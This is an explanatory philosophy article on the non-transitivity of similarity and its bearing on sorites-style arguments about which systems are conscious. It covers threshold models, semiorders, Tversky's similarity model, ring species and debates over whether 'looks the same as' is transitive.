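# The non-transitivity of similarity and arguments about which systems are conscious

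## Consciousness, similarity and the paradox of the heap: the basic ideas

Similarity is a non-transitive relation, which means that A can be similar to B, and B to C, while A is not similar to C. This fact plays a part in a long dispute in the philosophy of mind about which systems are conscious. A "system" here is anything that might be conscious, such as an animal, an embryo, a brain with artificial parts or a computer. Such systems can be arranged in a series so that each closely resembles the next while the two at the ends hardly resemble each other. Some philosophers argue from such series that experience is graded, with no sharp boundary between conscious and nonconscious systems. Their critics answer that the same form of reasoning would prove that a million grains of wheat are not a heap.

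The ancestors of a living person, traced back one parent at a time, form a series of this kind. Open Culture's *Richard Dawkins Explains Why There Was Never a First Human Being* (2012) describes a talk in which Dawkins, an evolutionary biologist, asked his audience to imagine a pile of photographs, one for each ancestor over 185 million generations. The oldest picture shows a fish, and no picture shows the first human being. The series continues back past the fish to single-celled microbes. Mark Ridley, in a review of Dawkins's *The Ancestor's Tale*, puts our mouse-like ancestors at 100 million years ago, the fish at 500 million and the microbes at 2 billion. Dawkins was talking about species, but one can also ask where in the series experience began. The living person has it and most people would say that the microbe did not, but every parent in between was very like its child.

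The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford raised the question in *Body and Mind* (1874). He observed that more of the messages entering a cat's eyes go straight out at her paws, without the detour through the higher brain that he called the "loop-line", and that this detour shrinks further down the scale of animals. He found no jump along the way large enough to bring in something wholly new, and thought nobody could point to the place in the line of descent where consciousness entered. He inferred that even an amoeba has something of the same nature as human consciousness, and that a very simple mental fact accompanies every motion of matter. He accepted continuity without inferring that some ancestors were half-conscious, so continuity alone does not dictate a graded view. John Q (2013), in *What is it like to be a bug?*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, traced the problem to common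 sense, since people ordinarily suppose that an entity either is conscious or is not, but there is no obvious dividing point between viruses and humans.

### Phenomenal consciousness

In ordinary use, "conscious" can mean awake, responsive, or aware of oneself. The dispute concerns phenomenal consciousness, also called "experience". A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, a phrase that the philosopher Thomas Nagel made famous in 1974.

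Phenomenal consciousness has no agreed analysis into simpler parts, and Eric Schwitzgebel's *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* defines it by example, as one might explain "furniture" by listing tables, chairs and desks and ruling out sinks and vacuum cleaners. His positive examples include the colours you see when you press your palms against your closed eyes, the taste of a drink, a tune imagined in the head, the sudden fear of a near-accident on the road, and dreams. Since dreams are included, experience does not require being awake. His negative examples include the growth of your fingernails, the absorption of fats in your gut, your standing disposition to answer "twenty-four" when asked for six times four, and a visual display shown for a few milliseconds and then masked by another image, even if the display later influences what you do. Phenomenal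 consciousness is the most obvious feature that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack.

The method works only if readers of the two lists pick out one obvious category and that category is not empty. Schwitzgebel thinks both conditions hold. He was replying to Keith Frankish, who thinks phenomenal consciousness does not exist.

The definition is useful for the ancestor series because it leaves so much undecided. A snail that reacts to a finger on its eyestalk would be conscious by definition if "conscious" meant "sensitive to stimuli", and nonconscious by definition if it meant "able to report one's own states through sophisticated introspection". The examples don't settle whether the snail is conscious. They all come from human life, so a waking adult human serves as the paradigm case, the clear case with which people compare everything else. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline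 consciousness*, classes a system as determinately conscious if it sometimes enters determinately conscious states, so a person in dreamless sleep still counts.

### Exact sameness and approximate similarity

Comparing a system with a paradigm case relies on similarity, and the logic of similarity limits what the comparison can prove. For any relation R, let xRy mean that x bears R to y.

- R is reflexive if everything bears it to itself: xRx for every x.
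- R is symmetric if xRy guarantees yRx.
- R is transitive if xRy and yRz together guarantee xRz.

"Taller than" is transitive but neither reflexive nor symmetric. "Born in the same year as" has all three properties, which makes it an equivalence relation. Any equivalence relation R sorts things into separate classes. If some z belongs both to the class of things that bear R to x and to the class of things that bear R to y, then zRx and zRy. Symmetry gives xRz, so xRy by transitivity. By transitivity again, anything that bears R to x also bears it to y, and the same reasoning works in the other direction. Two classes that share a member are therefore the same class. Reflexivity ensures that everything belongs to a class, even if it is the only member.

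A relation is non-transitive if the transitive pattern fails in at least one case, even if it holds in others. "Is the biological mother of" fails in every case: if Ann is Beth's mother and Beth is Carol's, Ann is not Carol's mother. "Is a friend of" fails only in some cases, since your friend's friend may also be your friend. Similarity, too, fails only in some cases. People who are 170, 171 and 172 centimetres tall are all similar in height, but if we keep adding people, each one centimetre taller than the last, the shortest and tallest will eventually not be similar. So when A is similar to B and B is similar to C, the non-transitivity of similarity means that A and C are not guaranteed to be similar, but it does not show that they are dissimilar.

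Much depends on whether the comparison is exact. Suppose that A has exactly the same mass as B, and B exactly the same mass as C. B has only one mass, and both A and C have it, so A and C have the same mass as each other. The reasoning works for any respect, that is, any feature in which one compares things, provided that the respect stays fixed. Exact sameness in a respect is therefore transitive, and indeed an equivalence relation. Approximate similarity, being close enough in the respect, gives no such guarantee, because there need be no single value that all three things have and the small differences can add up. (Once someone fixes how close is close enough, the failure is a matter of arithmetic.)

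Children are only approximately similar to their parents. If every child were exactly like its parent, the living person would be a copy of the microbe they descend from. The series of ancestors is therefore a chain of similar systems, in which each member is approximately similar to the next but the first and last are not similar.

On the common-sense view, every system either is conscious or is not, so having the same status with regard to consciousness is an equivalence relation with exactly two classes. If the person is in one class and the microbe is in the other, some parent and child in the line between them must be in different classes, however alike they were. Many people find this hard to believe, and the same discomfort with a sharp boundary underlies the paradox of the heap, the oldest puzzle about vague words.

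### The paradox of the heap

Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, usually gets the credit for the puzzle, whose other name, the sorites, comes from the Greek word for a heap. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), it goes as follows:

1. A single grain of wheat is not a heap.
2. If one grain is not a heap, neither are two.
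3. If two grains are not a heap, neither are three.
4. The same holds for each further grain, up to: if 999,999 grains are not a heap, neither are a million.
5. Therefore a million grains are not a heap.

The argument's only rule of inference is modus ponens, which derives "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". Each "if" statement seems plausible, but the conclusion is false. All the "if" statements are instances of one general claim: for every number n, if n grains are not a heap, then n + 1 grains are not a heap. This claim is called the tolerance premise, a name that goes back to the philosopher Crispin Wright, who used "tolerance" for the way a vague word seems to still apply after a very small change.

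The argument also works in reverse. A million grains make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain is a heap. Together, the two versions imply that every number of grains makes a heap and that no number does.

Rejecting the tolerance premise also has a consequence that is hard to accept. If one grain is not a heap and a million grains are, then there is a smallest number of grains that makes a heap, and removing a single grain from that heap leaves something that is not a heap. Theories of vagueness are largely attempts to avoid choosing between accepting and rejecting the premise, or to make one of those options easier to accept.

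For consciousness, the tolerance premise is that if one system in the chain is conscious, so is its neighbour. If we start with the living person and apply this premise to one parent at a time, we eventually conclude that a microbe was conscious. The matching premise, that a nonconscious parent never has a conscious child, leads from a nonconscious microbe to the conclusion that nobody alive today is conscious.

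According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sorites argument needs a word that is true of the first case and false of the last, and neighbouring cases that differ only slightly or are indiscriminable, meaning that an observer cannot tell them apart by comparing them. The ancestor series meets the condition on neighbours, and it meets the condition on the first and last cases unless Clifford is right about the amoeba. But a sorites argument also needs the cases to be ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, such as height for "tall", and here the parallel with the heap is less secure. We know that the number of grains matters to whether something is a heap, but we don't know for certain which physical or functional feature decides whether a system is conscious. A close resemblance between parent and child therefore doesn't rule out a difference in that feature.

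### Three meanings of "graded"

People who want to avoid saying either that microbes are conscious or that there was a first conscious child often say that experience is graded, but they can mean quite different things by this. In *The Light & the Room*, Andrew Lee distinguishes some of these meanings using the familiar metaphor that being conscious is having the lights on inside.

One meaning is that some conscious states are richer than others, as seeing a detailed scene is richer than hearing a faint hum. In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) distinguish five ways in which animals' conscious states can vary: perceptual richness, evaluative richness, integration at a time, integration across time, and self-consciousness. They deny that species can be ranked on a single scale. Almost nobody disputes that experiences vary in such ways, but this variation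 has no bearing on whether the boundary of consciousness is sharp, because even the poorest experience is still an experience. Lee makes the comparison with trees, which vary in height, age and number of leaves without one being more of a tree than another.

Alternatively, consciousness itself may come in degrees, so that one system is more conscious than another. People disagree about whether this makes sense. Lee (2023), in *Degrees of Consciousness*, argues that the answer depends on which theory of consciousness is true, and that on most theories consciousness does come in degrees. Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, add the linguistic argument that "conscious" sometimes works as a minimal-standard adjective like "wet", which applies to anything with even a little of the quality.

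Consciousness could come in degrees and still have a sharp boundary between none and a little. Lee gives the example of mass, which comes in degrees even though whether a thing has mass is never a matter of degree. If amounts of consciousness can be arbitrarily small, the first conscious child need only have had slightly more than its parent, so a sharp boundary would not require a large change between generations.

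The remaining meaning is that some systems are borderline cases, in which consciousness is neither determinately present nor determinately absent. This differs from dim consciousness, which is determinately present. It also differs from cases where we can't find out, as with some coma patients, because there may be a fact about the patient that nobody can discover. Schwitzgebel, who defends borderline consciousness, further distinguishes it from experience with vague content. Someone can picture a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles, and picturing the hen still determinately feels like something.

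A chain of systems has a sharp boundary where one system determinately has a property and the next determinately lacks it. If borderline cases lie between the clear cases, there is no such boundary. For Schwitzgebel, baldness has borderline cases. A man may be bald, not bald or in between, depending on a graded feature, chiefly the number of his hairs. But a property that depends on a graded feature need not have borderline cases, since it could in principle switch on sharply at an exact level of that feature.

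Writers do not always say whether they mean a low degree of consciousness or a borderline case. Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, argues that if materialism is true and complex traits evolve gradually, experience must also have arisen gradually, with stages when it was "partly present, partly absent". Taken alone, those words could have either meaning. He also warns against hastily inferring from gradualism that bacteria are conscious, since learning that height comes in degrees does not show that more people are tall than we thought.

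The argument from similarity is a reconstruction that combines claims from different authors. According to the argument, chains of systems connect the clearly conscious to the clearly nonconscious, and neighbours in a chain differ too little for experience to begin between them, so experience must come in degrees, with no sharp boundary. According to the sorites objection, this reasoning needs a tolerance premise, which says that a small enough difference never separates a case where a term applies from one where it doesn't. The same premise leads to the false conclusion that a million grains of wheat are not a heap, so the objection concludes that similarity between neighbours cannot show that the boundary is not sharp.

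## Why approximate similarity is not transitive

Approximate similarity can fail to be transitive for two reasons. Small differences may add up along a chain until the two ends are very different, as in the line of people arranged by height. Or the way in which things are similar may change from link to link, so that A and B are alike in one way, B and C in another, and A and C in neither.

### Small differences that add up

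The simplest model of accumulation gives each thing a position on a numerical scale, such as height or temperature, and fixes a threshold t. Two things are similar when their positions differ by at most t. If p(x) is the position of x, then:

x is similar to y if and only if |p(x) − p(y)| ≤ t

Suppose three things are at positions 0, 1 and 2, and two things are similar if they differ by at most t = 1. The things at 0 and 1 are similar, and so are the things at 1 and 2. But the things at 0 and 2 differ by 2, so they are not similar, and the relation is not transitive. It is still reflexive, since everything differs from itself by 0, and symmetric, since the order of comparison doesn't change the size of the difference.

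Similarity still fails to be transitive when the steps are smaller, but it takes more of them to reach things that are not similar. If neighbours differ by d, things n steps apart differ by n × d, so they stop being similar once n is greater than t/d. With t = 1 and d = 0.01, things 100 steps apart are similar and things 101 steps apart are not. If t = 0, similarity is exact sameness, which is always transitive. For any larger threshold, whether similarity is transitive depends on which positions are occupied. With t = 1, it is transitive among four things at positions 0, 1, 10 and 11, because they form two separate pairs. It stops being transitive if we add things at positions 2 to 9.

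The psychologist R. Duncan Luce brought this structure into economics. The theory of preference assumed that indifference is transitive, so that a person's options fall into equivalence classes of equally good things. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, replaced that assumption because people cannot discriminate perfectly between options. Dzhafarov and Perry (2014), in *Perceptual matching and sorites*, quote his example. A person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five is given 401 cups. Cup 0 contains one cube's weight of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the last, so cup 400 contains five cubes' weight. Luce thought it evident that the person would be indifferent between any cup and the next. But the person prefers cup 0 to cup 400, so their indifference is not transitive.

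Luce called the resulting structure a semiorder. In its simplest form, each cup has a value u, and the person prefers x to y only if u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than a fixed threshold t. The person is indifferent if the values differ by t or less. Preference is still transitive in this model. If u(x) > u(y) + t and u(y) > u(z) + t, then u(x) > u(z) + 2t, so the person also prefers x to z. Only indifference can fail to be transitive. Luce's own version is more general, since the just noticeable difference can vary with the starting value.

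The psychologists Dzhafarov and Perry doubt that any real person judges coffee the way the drinker in the example does. A person who compares the same two cups many times will sometimes call them the same and sometimes different, even if they contain equal amounts of sugar, so there may be no fixed threshold below which two cups taste the same. They add that Luce later stopped interpreting semiorders as ranges of stimuli that nobody can tell apart. This is a serious objection to the example as a claim about taste, and it matters for whether each colour in a series can look the same as the next while the first and last look different. But similarity defined by a fixed numerical threshold can still be non-transitive. Dzhafarov and Perry describe a computer program that prints "they match" whenever two numbers differ by less than 0.01. Given 1, 1.004, 1.008 and 1.012, it will match each number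 with the next but not the first with the last.

### How fast differences can add up

On a scale, two short steps cannot lead very far. Distances obey the triangle inequality, according to which a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

d(a, b) + d(b, c) ≥ d(a, c)

If every step in a chain has length t or less, the ends of a two-step chain are at most 2t apart, and the ends of an n-step chain are at most n × t apart. A chain between two things at distance D therefore needs at least D/t steps. This limit is a weak substitute for transitivity. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) notes that the triangle inequality implies that if a is quite similar to b, and b to c, then a and c cannot be very dissimilar.

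The psychologist Amos Tversky doubted that human judgements of similarity obey this limit. In an example he adapted from William James, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because the two are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all.

Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, think that psychologists have read too much into this example. Tversky offered it without measurements, and the triangle inequality is about distances, whereas most experiments ask people to rate similarity. To get a limit on similarity, Yearsley and colleagues used a law proposed by the psychologist Roger Shepard, on which similarity falls off exponentially with distance: Sim = e^(−d). Adding distances then corresponds to multiplying similarities, and the triangle inequality becomes:

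Sim(A, C) ≥ Sim(A, B) × Sim(B, C)

Suppose that similarity runs from 0 to 1 and that each pair of neighbours in a chain scores 0.8. Even if the similarity of two things can't be lower than the product of the scores linking them, that minimum is 0.64 for things two steps apart and only about 0.11 for things ten steps apart. It therefore guarantees very little about the ends of a long chain.

Yearsley and colleagues asked 431 people online to rate pairs taken from triplets such as razor, knife and fork, and they report that people can violate the limit. They chose triplets that they expected to get two high ratings and one low one, so the experiment is evidence that violations occur, but not that they are common. They also assume that the points on their nine-point rating scale are evenly spaced, and they accept that their argument would fail without this assumption.

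### Neighbours that are alike in different respects

Nothing adds up between Jamaica and Russia. The comparison simply moves from geography to politics. The same thing happens with three objects that have four features each:

- the first has features A, B, C and D;
- the second has C, D, E and F;
- the third has E, F, G and H.

The first and second objects share half their features, and so do the second and third. The first and third share none.

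If we always compare things in the same respect, one of the similarities no longer holds. If objects count as similar only when both have C and D, the first object is similar to the second, but the second is not similar to the third. Likewise, Cuba is not similar to Russia if only location counts. In a line of people arranged by height, however, every neighbouring pair is similar in height, so all the similarities hold.

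One could object that this is accumulation again. If we count all the letters together and measure the difference between two objects by the number of letters that only one of them has, neighbours differ by four and the ends by eight. The difference between the ends then equals the sum of the two smaller differences, which is the most the triangle inequality allows. Tversky represented tones that differ only in pitch this way, as a chain of overlapping sets. Counting the letters together is reasonable for pitch because they stand only for places on one scale, but there is no similar reason to add a difference in countries' latitude to a difference in their form of government.

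Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that many ordinary words cover things connected by overlapping features. His example was "game". Some games are competitive, some need skill and some depend on luck, but he denied that all games share any one feature. He called this family resemblance, because members of a family resemble one another in different ways, such as build, gait or eye colour. Family resemblance explains how one word could apply to both ABCD and EFGH, but not where the word stops applying, because GHIJ is as close to EFGH as EFGH is to CDEF. One could go from chess to a war game played on a map, then to a military exercise, then to a war.

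### Goodman's objection to similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that we learn very little from being told that two things are similar until someone says in what respect. In a 1972 essay, available in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020), he argued that any two things share some property, so if one shared property were enough, everything would be similar to everything else. If similarity required sharing every property, no two things would be similar.

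Counting shared properties doesn't show which things are more similar either. For the purposes of counting, Goodman treats a property as a class of things, and every pair then shares the same number of properties. In a world of three things, any two belong together to exactly two classes, the class of just those two and the class of all three. In a world of n things, a class that contains a given pair can include or leave out each of the other n − 2, so every pair shares exactly 2^(n−2) properties.

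Goodman argues that counting only important properties does not settle which things are most alike, because importance changes with the person and the occasion. At an airport, a bystander may compare bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by destination, so they may disagree about which bags are most alike.

He contrasts similarity with motion. "It is moving" is incomplete without a frame of reference, and "they are similar" is incomplete without a respect in which they are similar. Adding a frame of reference completes the statement about motion, but adding the respect makes the word "similar" unnecessary. To say that two things are similar in being red is just to say that both are red.

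This has a consequence for transitivity that Goodman does not draw. If A and B are both red, and B and C are both red, then A and C are both red. So when the respect is a yes/no feature, naming it removes the failure of transitivity along with the word "similar". When the respect is graded, the failure remains, because "similar in height" becomes "differ in height by at most t", which is the threshold model again. Stating the respect therefore prevents failures that come from a change of respect, but not those that come from accumulated differences.

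Goodman also gives an example in which similarity is transitive but the things compared have no one feature in common. One disc is half red and half blue, another half blue and half yellow, and a third half yellow and half red. Each disc shares a colour with each of the others, but no colour appears on all three.

### Tversky's model of similarity judgements

Tversky's model puts the choice of respects into the calculation. Let A and B be the sets of features that a person considers when comparing a and b. The similarity of a to b is:

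S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

A ∩ B contains the features that a and b share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are non-negative weights. Shared features raise the score and unshared ones lower it. The features, their prominence and the weights can change with context, so Goodman's bystander and pilot can disagree about the bags without either being wrong.

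Tversky also gives a version that keeps similarity between 0 and 1 by dividing the measure of the shared features by the sum of that measure and the weighted measures of each item's unshared features. If every letter counts equally and the weights α and β are both ½, then ABCD and CDEF score 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = ½, while ABCD and EFGH score 0.

The model predicts that similarity need not be symmetric. Tversky supposed that people judging how similar a is to b focus on a, so a's unshared features count for more than b's (α > β). A less prominent thing should therefore seem more similar to a more prominent one than the other way round. He tested this on Israeli students with 21 pairs of countries. In a group of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two further groups of 77 students rated the similarity of all the pairs, with each pair shown to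 the two groups in opposite orders. The average rating was higher when the less prominent country was compared to the more prominent one.

The choice of phrase might reflect habits of speech, but another experiment avoided this problem. Thirty-two people saw two letters flash up one after the other, for about a millisecond each, and judged whether they were identical. One letter was a fixed standard. People wrongly said "same" on 17.1% of trials when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and on 12.4% when the other letter contained the standard. The effect is real but not large, and Tversky accepted that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others. The asymmetry could still affect comparisons with a paradigm case, since "a chimpanzee is like a human" and "a human is like a chimpanzee" may get different ratings.

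Tversky's model assumes that we can list a thing's features before judging what it resembles. According to *On the similarity of features*, people identify features by judging similarity, so nobody can define them in advance or independently of context. If that is right, the model describes patterns in people's judgements, but we cannot use it to determine which similarities matter.

### Ring species

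In biology, there seem to be chains of similar things for which nobody has to choose a threshold. In a ring species, neighbouring populations around a barrier interbreed, but the two populations where the ring closes do not, even though they live side by side. Interbreeding requires animals to be similar enough in things like song, appearance and genes, though it is not itself a similarity. It is symmetric but not transitive around a ring.

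The greenish warbler is a standard example. It lives in the forests around the Tibetan Plateau, and its song and plumage change gradually from one population to the next. In Siberia, where the eastern and western branches meet, the birds differ in song and rarely if ever interbreed. An older textbook example is the chain of gulls around the Arctic, whose two ends, the herring gull and the lesser black-backed gull, meet in Europe.

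Genetic evidence has weakened both cases. The herring gulls of Europe turned out not to descend from the North American gulls that were supposed to complete the ring. Among the warblers, geneticists found signs of past breaks in the flow of genes around the plateau, and of some exchange between the two Siberian forms. A break matters because the populations on either side were once separate groups, so a boundary could naturally be drawn between them. A series that looks continuous today may have had gaps in the past. None of this shows that interbreeding is transitive, but it does show that one has to check the links rather than rely on an overall impression of gradual change.

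An unbroken ring would be hard to classify. Under one rule, populations that interbreed belong to the same species, so all the warblers would be one species. Under another, populations that live together without interbreeding belong to different species, so the two Siberian forms would be separate species. The two rules cannot both be right for an unbroken ring, because "belongs to the same species as" is transitive and "interbreeds with" is not.

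### Why a chain must be split somewhere

The same difficulty arises for things other than species. Suppose x₁, x₂, …, xₙ form a chain in which each thing is similar to the next, and F is a yes/no property that x₁ has and xₙ lacks. Then the chain contains at least one split pair, meaning two similar neighbours of which one has F and the other lacks it.

The proof starts with the earliest thing in the chain that lacks F, xₖ, which exists because the chain is finite and xₙ lacks F. Since x₁ has F, xₖ is not x₁, so it has a predecessor, xₖ₋₁. The predecessor does not lack F, because xₖ is the earliest thing that does. In classical logic everything either has F or lacks it, so xₖ₋₁ has F. Therefore xₖ₋₁ and xₖ are a split pair.

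If F is true of the thing at position 0 and false of the thing at position 2, it must be either true or false of the thing at position 1. Either way, F differs between two adjacent things that are similar. The proof doesn't establish which pair differs, or whether anyone could find out. It doesn't assume that similarity is symmetric, so Tversky's results don't undermine it, and it still holds if each adjacent pair is similar in a different respect. If consciousness is a yes/no property that our microbial ancestors lacked, then somewhere in our line of descent there was a parent and offspring who were similar, but only one of them was conscious.

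So if some things in a chain have a yes/no property and others lack it, the property must separate at least one pair of similar neighbours. Dzhafarov and Perry make the same point with the cups of coffee. Someone who tastes one cup at a time and sorts them into "too sweet" and "not too sweet" cannot put every cup in the same category as the next while putting the first and last in different categories. But someone who compares the cups in pairs can judge that each matches the next and that the first does not match the last. These judgments are consistent because "matches" may mean only "is approximately equal to", whereas being in the same category is exact sameness.

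An equivalence relation, such as being born in the same year, does not cause this problem. A law that applies to everyone born in 1990 or later never separates two people born in the same year, and no chain of such pairs can cross from one year into the next. But the law does separate some people born within a year of each other, such as a person born on 31 December 1989 and one born the next day.

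Call two things linked if a chain runs from one to the other in which each thing is similar to the next. If similarity is reflexive and symmetric, being linked is an equivalence relation, even when similarity is not transitive. A yes/no property never separates similar things exactly when it never divides a linked group. Similar things are always linked, so a property that divides no linked group cannot separate them. If a property does divide a linked group, some chain runs from a thing that has the property to a thing that lacks it, and two neighbors in that chain must differ. For example, suppose positions are similar when they are at most t = 1 apart. With positions 0, 1, 10 and 11, a property can change between 1 and 10 without separating a similar pair. If we fill in the positions between them, every boundary separates a similar pair.

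Some split pairs are easy to accept. Having feature A separates ABCD from CDEF even though they share half their features, but the shared features have nothing to do with whether they have A. The law about birth years also seems acceptable, since legislators had to draw the line somewhere. The heap is more troubling because neighbours are alike in what makes something a heap. One response is to replace the yes/no property with numerical degrees of truth, so that the change can be spread over the whole chain.

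## Whether "feels the same as" is transitive

A parent and child in the line of descent are only approximately similar, so nobody expects the relation between them to be transitive. "Feels the same as", by contrast, sounds like exact sameness in one respect, so if one headache feels the same as a second, and the second feels the same as a third, it seems that the first must feel the same as the third. Many philosophers since the 1950s have nevertheless held that this relation can fail to be transitive. Their evidence comes mostly from colour vision, so most of the dispute is about "looks the same as".

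### Patches that match their neighbours

Goodman defended the traditional view in *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), and in 1968 David Armstrong gave it a well-known example. Three samples of cloth, A, B and C, differ very slightly in colour. Nobody can tell A from B by looking, or B from C, but people can tell A from C. This is not puzzling as a fact about the cloth, because the samples have three different colours. Armstrong used the example against the theory that seeing a sample involves an inner, mental item with exactly the colour that the sample appears to have. On that theory, the items for A and B have the same colour, and so do the items for B and C, but the items for A and C do not. This is impossible because exact sameness of colour is transitive, so Armstrong rejected the inner items.

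According to *Indiscriminability and the Sameness of Appearance* (Farkas, 2006), Michael Dummett concluded that there are no phenomenal properties, meaning properties that two experiences share when things appear the same way in both.

In 1975 Crispin Wright turned the example into a proof, which *Perceptual Indiscriminability* (de Clercq and Horsten, 2004) sets out step by step. The proof concerns a patch that changes from red to yellow so smoothly that an observer never sees it jump, and that never turns back towards an earlier colour. Two stages of the change match if the observer cannot tell them apart. Wright supposes, for the sake of argument, that matching is transitive.

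1. Choose two stages, D and E, that the observer can tell apart but that are so close together that every stage between them matches D or matches E.
2. No stage between them matches both, because D would then match E by transitivity.
3. The stages from D to E therefore fall into two neighbouring groups, those that match D and those that match E.
4. No stage in D's group matches a stage in E's group, because transitivity would again make D match E.
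5. The observer should therefore see a jump where the two groups meet. But the observer never sees a jump, so matching is not transitive.

Step 1 assumes that our powers of discrimination are finite. De Clercq and Horsten think that little else is needed, and they offer a simpler proof that applies the threshold model to perception. Suppose that an observer can tell position a of a clock hand from position b, but can never tell apart positions closer together than some distance d. Since the hand moves continuously, a chain of steps shorter than d leads from a to b, and each position in the chain matches the next.

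Any such chain contains three members for which transitivity fails. One member is the earliest that the observer can tell apart from the first. The member just before it matches both, but those two do not match each other. Speaks (2009), in *Intentionalism and phenomenal continua*, thinks this makes the traditional view less obvious than it seemed. Many people find it easy to imagine a long series of experiences that changes without a noticeable step. It is harder to imagine three experiences where the middle one is exactly like each of the others but those two are noticeably different.

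### Fara's argument from identity

Delia Graff Fara denied that any such trio exists. In *Phenomenal continua and the sorites* (2001), she appealed to two claims that she regarded as truisms: if two things look the same, then the way they look is the same, and if two things look the same and one of them looks red, so does the other.

The claim about ways of looking leads to transitivity. Let L(x) be the way x looks to someone. If A looks the same as B, then L(A) = L(B), and if B looks the same as C, then L(B) = L(C). Identity is transitive, so L(A) = L(C). A therefore looks the same as C, provided that things with the same look always look the same.

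Chuard and Corry, in *Looks Non-transitive!*, reply to the claim about red. Suppose that patch 5 looks the same as patch 6, and patch 6 the same as patch 7, but patch 5 does not look the same as patch 7. All three can still look red, since red covers many shades, so Fara's truism about red holds even if transitivity fails. They add that her way of blocking the paradox needs only one visible break somewhere in a series of thirty patches from red to yellow, so transitivity could still fail between breaks. Both points seem right, but neither refutes the argument from L(x). Chuard and Corry concede in a note that their first point may not hold for a predicate as precise as "looks exactly the same colour as patch 1 looks", though they think one can still resist the contradiction.

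Fara also argued that two assumptions in Wright's proof, that the change is smooth and that our powers of discrimination are finite, contradict each other. She took a change to be smooth if, whenever an object appears to change over some interval, it appears to change by a smaller amount over part of that interval. But if our powers of discrimination are finite, there is a smallest apparent change. De Clercq and Horsten agree that the assumptions are contradictory on her definition of "smooth", but they think Wright meant only that neighbouring stages look the same, which follows from finite discrimination.

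That leaves finite discrimination itself, which Fara did not find evident. The hour hand of a clock looks still for any period of twenty seconds, but over a long enough time it looks to have moved. One explanation is that its apparent position is the same at the start and end of every such period. Fara preferred the explanation that its apparent position differs between the start and end of at least one such period, and we fail to notice. De Clercq and Horsten call this absurd, because people would then lack direct knowledge of whether two things look the same to them.

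They describe Fara as holding that the apparent position changes constantly, but the passage they quote requires only one unnoticed change. A digital thermometer that rounds to whole degrees has limited resolution, yet "gives the same reading as" is transitive. However close two temperatures are, they can get different readings if they fall on either side of a rounding point, as 20.49 and 20.51 do. If looks change in small steps like these, "looks the same as" can be transitive even though discrimination is limited. But the steps must be too small to notice, unlike the thermometer's change from 20 to 21.

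Rejecting transitivity also has a drawback. De Clercq and Horsten acknowledge that anyone who rejects it must say either that things can look the same without having the same look, or that things can have the same look and still look different. Another option is to stop talking about "looks" altogether.

### Does the middle patch look the same both times?

An observer who compares patch A with B, B with C, and A with C sees B in two different settings. If B looks slightly different beside A than beside C, no single look links A to C, and the three judgements do not show that transitivity fails. Frank Jackson and R. J. Pinkerton raised this objection in 1973, and Diana Raffman later developed it. Raffman ties indiscriminability to a context, so that objects are indiscriminable in a context if people always judge them the same when comparing them in that context. Comparing the patches in pairs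 therefore does not establish that they would all keep their looks if someone saw the whole series together. Her point is about how patches look in different settings, whereas contextualism about vague words is about changes in what a word applies to.

In *Anti-Atomism about Color Representation*, John Morrison (2013) thinks that this objection has an implausible consequence. He describes a shopper, Jonah, who picks out three grey paint chips. Jonah cannot tell the first from the second, or the second from the third, but he can tell the first from the third. We could repeat his comparisons in a laboratory with the same lighting, background and even pupil size, so that the only difference is which chips are side by side. The objection explains every such case only if a tiny change in a neighbouring chip always changes how a chip looks. But then a flickering lamp or a brightly coloured object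 crossing the room should also change how everything looks, and ordinary objects would hardly ever look the same from one moment to the next.

This is a strong objection to the claim that looks always shift, though it does not show that they never do. In *A Note on the Phenomenal Sorites*, the philosopher Peter Pagin accepts that appearance depends on context but argues that a modified version of non-transitivity still holds.

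### Seeing a difference without seeing two colours

Morrison traces the dispute to an assumption he calls atomism, the view that whether two objects look the same colour depends on how each one looks. Atomism implies transitivity, because looking the same then means having exactly the same look, and exact sameness is transitive. Fara assumes atomism in her argument when she gives each patch a look, L(x).

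Morrison reverses the order of explanation, holding that a chip looks charcoal grey because we see it as the same colour as some things, whiter than others and blacker than others. Jonah's experience represents the first chip as the same colour as the second, the second as the same colour as the third, and the first as a different colour from the third. Since these relations are inconsistent, his experience doesn't represent any exact shade for the chips. Taken one at a time, the first and third chips therefore don't differ in how they look, although they look different from each other. The view preserves Jonah's judgements, but it implies that someone can study a chip in good light and not see it as any exact shade.

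One could avoid this problem by saying that the chips only ever look roughly the same, since rough sameness is not transitive. Morrison objects that different parts of an evenly painted wall seem to look exactly the same. Benj Hellie argues that colour perception is inexact, but in *Exactness, inexactness, and the non-transitivity of perceptual indiscriminability* (2008), Pelling finds Hellie's argument inconclusive.

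David Papineau's *Can We Really See a Million Colours?* (2015) also separates seeing a difference from seeing each colour, for reasons that have more to do with psychology. People can tell apart well over a million colour samples seen side by side. Papineau denies that this shows they have over a million different conscious responses to single colours, as most philosophers infer. He proposes that the visual system sorts each surface into one of perhaps a hundred categories (the number is only illustrative), while a separate process registers that two adjacent surfaces differ, and perhaps which is redder or brighter. On this view, we can see immediately that two shades of orange differ, even if each produces the same response on its own.

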